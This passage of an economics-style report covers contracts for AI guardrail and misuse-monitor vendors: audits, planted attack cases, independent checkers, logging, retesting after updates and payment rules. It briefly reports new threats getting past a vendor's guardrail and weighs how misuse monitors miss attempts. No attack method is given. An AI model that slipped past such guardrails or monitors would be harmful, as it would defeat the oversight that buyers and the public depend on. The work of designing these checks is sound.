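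Velasevic and colleagues also describe a "betting" audit for buyers who don't know how the models perform. Suppose a guardrail vendor promises to catch 90% of planted attacks, and the auditor worries that the vendor has switched to a lenient setting that catches only 70%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each planted attack that the guardrail will miss it. With bets of the right size, each miss triples the balance and each catch cuts it by 22%. The buyer withholds payment if the balance is above $20 when the auditor stops betting.

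A vendor that keeps its promise throughout has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment this way, no matter when the buyer leaves. If the vendor has moved to the lenient setting, the balance will take, on average, a little over 20 planted attacks to pass $20.

The audit needs only the results and the promised level, but to set the payment, the buyer must know the quality and cost of both of the provider's options. The theory assumes that the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, that the provider chooses between two options, and that the buyer may leave at the worst possible moment for the contract. In calculations with benchmark data, a contract designed to deter the provider from using one older Claude model also deterred it from using any other Claude alternative on the leaderboard, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Nobody appears to have tried such a contract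 with a guardrail vendor.

### Checkers and logs

Whoever chooses and pays the checker can influence the results, which is why the Gujarat trial took that choice away from the industrial plants. Large platforms have used outside checkers, but only for limited tasks. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's enforcement figures were fairly stated under the specified criteria. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* assesses the statistics behind YouTube's estimate of how many views go to rule-breaking videos. Such checks can catch invented figures or poor sampling, but they don't show whether the platform's rules define harm sensibly.

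The shop can hire the checker itself if the results only inform its decision to renew. If they also determine the vendor's pay, the shop gains from a harsh checker and the vendor from a lenient one, so the checker should earn a flat fee and neither side should be able to dismiss it alone. The checker should also label cases without seeing the guardrail's verdicts, or the guardrail's accuracy score may mostly measure the checker's tendency to agree with them.

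An AI reviewer should be a different model from the guardrail, so that the two are less likely to miss the same attacks. Pinterest keeps its reviewing model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes plans to use AI to measure harmful content as well as to enforce rules, which makes this separation more important.

The shop needs its own log of each request and answer, with the guardrail's score, verdict, threshold and version, and any later refund, complaint or appeal. If the vendor returns only a verdict, the shop can't use the cheaper sampling method based on risk scores. Dobi and colleagues also store the selection weight of each sampled item and the version of the reviewer's instructions, so that Pinterest can audit old figures. The shop's log will contain personal data, so the shop should limit who can read it and how long it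 keeps the data.

### How often to test again

Attacks change quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guardrail from the security firm Sangfor needed updates for 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The version in use at the end of March scored between 77 and 94 out of 100 on six standard benchmarks, but between 22 and 84 on six of the new threats. Low scores are not surprising, because the researchers chose threats that were getting past the guardrail, but they would have been hard to predict from the benchmark results. The guardrail also wrongly blocked 67% of the legitimate requests in a test of role-play prompts, so a new style of request can increase both missed attacks and false alarms.

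Updates can also cause new errors. Sangfor's automated system produces an update in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand, and its rules allow a release even if the score on an earlier threat falls by up to five points. These are the company's own figures, and other vendors may update less often.

The shop should therefore run its planted cases after every update and at least monthly, adding new attacks each time. A random review every few months is probably enough unless the results on the planted cases change suddenly. Moving from the middle setting to the lenient one costs the shop $92,080 per million requests, so a $7,300 review is worthwhile if it has at least an 8% chance of catching such a move a million requests sooner.

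## Writing the contract

The right payment rule depends mainly on the kind of harm the control is meant to prevent. *Payment by results* (2015), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, lists ten features that make a service suitable for outcome pay. Four questions based on that list cover most of what a guardrail buyer needs to know.

- **Is the harm frequent?** The buyer needs enough cases in each payment period to tell good work from bad. Suppose the shop traces an average of five missed harms a month at the middle setting and 15 at the lenient one. A limit of nine would fail a vendor at the middle setting about 3% of the time and pass a lenient one about 7% of the time. If the averages were one and three, a limit of two would pass the lenient vendor 42% of the time.
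- **Can the buyer trace it to the control?** If not, the buyer has to estimate missed harm from samples or planted cases.
- **Does it come to light quickly?** When results take a long time to appear, the National Audit Office expects suppliers to prefer a larger fixed fee.
- **Does the vendor control most of it?** The Cabinet Office's *Risk Allocation and Pricing Approaches guidance note* says that several high-profile UK government contracts wrongly tied suppliers' pay to factors beyond their control. For a guardrail, these include the number of attacks and the buyer's own security.

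| Payment rule | Frequent? | Traceable? | Quickly visible? | Within the vendor's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage pay | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | No, because the buyer sets the threshold |
| Fixed fee with audits | No, or | no, or | no | Partly |
| Fee adjusted for both errors | Yes | Partly, if the buyer can estimate the rest | Within a few months | Mostly |
| Full liability | Yes | Almost always | Within the claim period | Almost entirely |

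Full liability also requires a minimum approval rate, as in Riskified's contracts, and a vendor that can afford to pay. The official guidance comes from services such as job placement and the rehabilitation of offenders. It applies reasonably well to guardrails because its questions are about measurement and control, which matter in any outcome contract.

A buyer who controls the threshold often needs only a usage or fixed fee, because the vendor can't move the threshold and the buyer can test whether an update has changed the scores. The Cabinet Office advises authorities that pay for outputs not to also dictate the supplier's methods. By the same reasoning, a shop that sets its own threshold shouldn't fine the vendor for the wrongful blocks that result.

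A fixed fee does little to protect quality by itself. Velasevic and colleagues prove that when payment depends only on time, the provider always earns more by using the cheaper model. The proof does not account for renewal or reputation, so the audits need to affect whether the vendor keeps the contract.

Fixed fees have one advantage over usage pay, which is that a buyer who has already paid for a million checks saves nothing by skipping some of them. According to Bain, about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing sell a set capacity and give no refund for what the customer doesn't use.

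The Centre for Public Impact argues that outcome-based contracting leads to gaming and doesn't produce good outcomes in practice. The evidence from healthcare is more mixed, since the English four-hour target seems to have saved lives despite gaming. But Bain finds that outcome deals are slow to negotiate and hard to bill at scale, so a buyer should have a clear reason for choosing one.

### A penalty for both kinds of error

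Suppose the shop wants the vendor to choose the threshold, so it pays $5,000 per million requests, minus 2% of the shop's losses from errors. At the costs used earlier, the shop deducts $1 for each missed harm and 2 cents for each wrongful block. The first row of the table shows what the vendor keeps if the shop sees every error. In the other rows, the shop sees every wrongful block but traces only some of the missed harms.

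| Missed harms traced | Deduction per traced miss | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $1,960 | $3,802 | $3,710 |
| 20% | $1 | $4,360 | $4,602 | $3,950 |
| 5% | $1 | $4,810 | $4,752 | $3,995 |
| 5% | $20 | $1,960 | $3,802 | $3,710 |

When the shop sees every error, the vendor earns the most at the middle setting, which is also best for the shop. But the vendor earns only $92 more there than at the strict setting, so one that dislikes bad publicity might choose the strict setting anyway, which would cost the shop $4,600. The vendor has a stronger reason to avoid the lenient setting, which would earn it $1,842 less than the middle setting and cost the shop $92,080.

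If the shop traces less than about 8% of missed harms, the vendor earns most with the lenient setting. The shop can correct this by dividing the deduction per traced miss by the share of misses it traces. If it traces 5%, the deduction becomes $20, and the vendor's average pay is the same as if the shop traced everything.

The drawback is that the vendor's pay varies more from month to month. At 5%, the shop traces about 50 misses a month at the middle setting, and the total deduction typically varies by about $140 by chance. At 0.5%, it traces about five misses and deducts $200 for each. Even a vendor that never changes its setting could lose $200 one month and $2,000 another.

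Below 2%, the deduction for one traced miss exceeds the $50 the miss cost the shop. The Cabinet Office says agreed damages should be a genuine advance estimate of the loss, so the shop should take legal advice before setting a deduction above $50.

The shop also has to estimate the traced share, and an estimate that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. Suppose the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 15%. If the shop assumes 15%, it deducts $6.67 per traced miss, and the middle setting pays best anywhere in that range. If it assumes 7% and the truth is 15%, the strict setting pays best. (With finer settings, a share that is too high would still make the vendor somewhat too lenient.)

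The shop should track wrongful blocks as carefully as misses. If it traces every miss but sees fewer than about 88% of wrongful blocks, the vendor earns the most with the strict setting. The shop should therefore estimate the number of wrongful blocks from a random sample instead of waiting for complaints.

#### Using planted cases instead

The shop can avoid relying on the traced share by basing the deductions on planted cases. Each month it could send 400 attacks and 400 legitimate requests through the guardrail, and deduct $25 for each attack that passes and $49.50 for each legitimate request blocked. The vendor's average pay at each setting would be the same as in the first row of the table. Chance would typically move the deduction for missed attacks by about $150, roughly as much as when the shop traces 5% of real ones.

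Apart from the need for realistic test cases, the main drawback of deducting for planted cases is that it shifts the risk of a surge in attacks from the vendor to the shop. If attacks doubled, a vendor at the middle setting would lose about $1,000 more under deductions for real misses, through no fault of its own. Under deductions for planted cases, it would lose nothing extra but would have no new reason to tighten the threshold. The shop would have to recalculate the deductions whenever the pattern of attacks changed.

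#### Can the vendor afford it, and is it worth checking?

The two sides can bargain over the base fee because it doesn't affect which setting earns the vendor the most. At $5,000, it looks high next to the $150 the shop would pay by usage. A base fee of $1,348 would leave the vendor $150 at the middle setting and $58 at the strict one, but at the lenient setting the vendor would owe the shop $1,692. Most vendors would want to be paid extra for taking that risk.

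Small vendors may be unable to take on the risk of deductions at all. The Cabinet Office recommends capping deductions at the profit on the contract and paying part of the fee regardless of results. If the base fee is $5,000 and the vendor's costs are $2,000, the cap would be $3,000, which changes little because the lenient setting leads to $3,040 in deductions. A cap below $1,198 would remove the incentive, because the vendor would reach it at every setting and lose the same amount.

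A 2% share would also give the vendor little reason to improve the detector. The better detector described earlier would save the shop $25,000 but the vendor only $500, so the shop would need to pay a separate bonus for it.

Checking can also cost more than it saves. For a smaller shop that handles 20,000 requests a month with the same mix of cases, the lenient setting costs about $1,842 a month more than the middle one. Reviewing every request at 50 cents would cost $10,000 a month. That shop should pay by usage, keep control of the threshold and run a few planted cases. The National Audit Office likewise tells buyers to estimate the cost of monitoring before they choose to pay by outcome.

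### The main terms

GO Lab's *How to write the rules for payment* says an outcome contract needs written rules on when the buyer pays and what evidence the buyer needs. The draft below sets out these rules for the shop's refund guardrail, using the version of the penalty that counts real errors.

| Term | Draft wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The vendor sets the threshold. The shop may overrule it, and then bears the cost of any extra errors. | Disputes over who caused an error |
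| Outcome definition | A missed harm is a refund that the guardrail passed and that the checker finds to be false. Only the checker may exclude a case. | Relabelling misses as out of scope |
| Both errors | The shop deducts $1 for each missed harm and 2 cents for each wrongful block, using the checker's estimates of the totals. | Approval bias and rejection bias |
| Delayed payment | The shop pays $3,500 at the end of the month and settles the balance after 90 days. | Paying before slow harms come to light |
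| Clawback | If errors come to light within a year, the vendor repays what the shop should have deducted. If it hid them, it repays double. | Profiting from delay or concealment |
| Cap | Deductions can't exceed $3,000 per million requests, unless the vendor hid errors. | Bankrupting the vendor or scaring it away |
| Independent checking | Both sides choose the checker and pay it a flat fee. It labels cases without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. | A vendor or buyer that marks its own work |
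| Model changes | The vendor gives the shop 15 days to test each routine update. Urgent updates may start at once. | Unannounced changes in strictness |
| Logs | The shop receives every score, verdict and version number as the guardrail produces them. | A vendor that controls the evidence against it |
| Exit | The shop may leave with 30 days' notice. It pays for the requests handled so far, and the 90-day settlement still applies. | Leaving early to avoid a payment or a deduction |

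At the lenient setting, the $1,500 the shop holds back wouldn't cover the $3,040 deduction, so the shop would also need the clawback. Holding back more would reduce the need for the clawback but could leave a small vendor short of cash.

The Cabinet Office recommends testing a payment rule at several levels of performance and giving bidders worked examples. The shop could attach the table of the vendor's earnings to the contract, which would also make it easier to spot a setting that pays the vendor too much.

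#### Borrowing official clauses

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a new clause for contracts involving large language models. Robles reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) that it took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes changes industry groups had requested. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure.

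Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If it identifies a change that weakens guardrails or degrades performance, it must also report the change within seven days. Zava points out that this report isn't advance warning. The shop would also want notice of changes that make the guardrail stricter.

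The testing requirement for a guardrail needs an exception for emergencies. A shop that insisted on testing every update for 15 days would stay exposed to new attacks that the vendor could already stop. For urgent updates, the vendor could run the old version alongside the new one for 15 days so that the shop can compare their verdicts.

The GSA clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The shop should ask for the same provision, because standard terms may let the vendor change the model without notice.

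The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are more useful on audits, though they are a working document and don't represent the Commission's official position. They let the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, using an independent auditor if it wishes. The buyer pays the auditor and compensates the supplier for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach.

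The clauses require suppliers to test against measures and limits agreed in advance, but leave buyers to fill in the required accuracy. For a guardrail, buyers should specify two figures, one for each kind of error. By default, the supplier keeps the logs and hands them over at the end, with real-time access as an option. The shop should insist on real-time access because it needs the logs to calculate each month's payment.

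The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also includes a light version for AI that isn't high-risk. Sanchez-Graells warned in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the 2023 light version had no default terms for audits or corrective action, and in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* called the 2025 update "really minor". A buyer starting from the light version should therefore check whether those terms are still missing.

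Zava reports that when a contract ends, the GSA clause requires contractors to delete government data, including any model weights they fine-tuned with it, and to document the deletion. The shop should collect its logs before the vendor deletes anything. The National Audit Office also suggests having approved alternative suppliers ready to step in. For a guardrail, this could mean keeping a second vendor's product connected but switched off.

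### A support chatbot's content filter

Suppose the shop also wants a filter for abusive messages and offensive answers. Both are frequent and quickly visible, and the shop can set the filter's threshold itself, so paying by usage fits under the table of payment rules.

The shop shouldn't simply copy the threshold from its refund guardrail. Suppose a missed message costs $2 instead of $50, and everything else stays the same.

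| Setting | Shop's loss per million requests |
|---|---|
| No filter | $20,000 |
| Lenient | $7,980 |
| Middle | $11,900 |
| Strict | $50,100 |

The lenient setting is now best, and the strict one is worse than having no filter. A vendor that applied one threshold to both kinds of harm would serve the shop badly, so the contract should guarantee a separate threshold for each.

A 2% penalty would make the lenient setting only $78 more profitable for the vendor than the middle one, which wouldn't justify the cost of negotiating the penalty. The shop can accept the vendor's standard usage price and focus on the terms for updates, logs and exit. It should keep up the regular tests and reviews described earlier. If the same chatbot can issue refunds, the refunds need the stricter guardrail and a separate payment rule.

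### A monitor for rare catastrophic misuse

Suppose an AI company hires a vendor to watch for users seeking help with a biological weapon. Serious attempts are rare, a missed one might not be discovered for years, and investigators might never connect it to the monitor. The outcome also depends heavily on things outside the vendor's control, such as what the AI model will reveal.

Paying by outcome would fail here even if investigators traced every miss. Suppose a serious attempt happens once every 20 years on average. A good monitor misses 10% of attempts, while a cheap one misses 50% and saves the vendor $200,000 a year. Over a three-year contract, there is an 86% chance of no attempt. A vendor would earn a bonus for no missed attempts 98.5% of the time with the good monitor and 93% of the time with the cheap one.

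Making the vendor liable for misses works no better. The good monitor costs $600,000 more over the three years and prevents an average of 0.06 misses, so the penalty for a miss would have to be at least $10 million before the good monitor was worth buying for the vendor. A vendor with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it would still save money with the cheap monitor. The National Audit Office advises against outcome pay for services whose failure could have "dire consequences for public safety", because buyers need closer control over them.

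The company should pay a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper staffing, and run its own tests of the monitor. If the company plants 50 realistic attempts each quarter, the good monitor will miss about five and the cheap one about 25. With a limit of 12 misses, the chance of misjudging either monitor is below 1%. Outside experts should keep adding new attempts to the test.

The contract should also specify how much review the company is buying. When a missed harm could cost billions, the threshold formula gives an extremely low threshold, so the monitor might flag far more sessions than anyone could read. Instead of using a threshold, the company could require the vendor's staff to read the 200 highest-scoring sessions every day. A fee per flag would reward the vendor for flagging more sessions than the reviewers can handle. Nearly all the flagged users will be innocent, so someone at the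 company should decide what to do about each serious case.

The vendor can still be liable for failures that are easy to observe, such as downtime, unread flags or a concealed test result. It should report an outage within minutes, and the company should decide in advance whether to suspend the riskiest uses of its model until the monitor works again. If the vendor fails a quarterly test, it could have 30 days to fix the problem while a backup monitor runs alongside the vendor's, because cancelling the contract at once could leave the company with no monitor.
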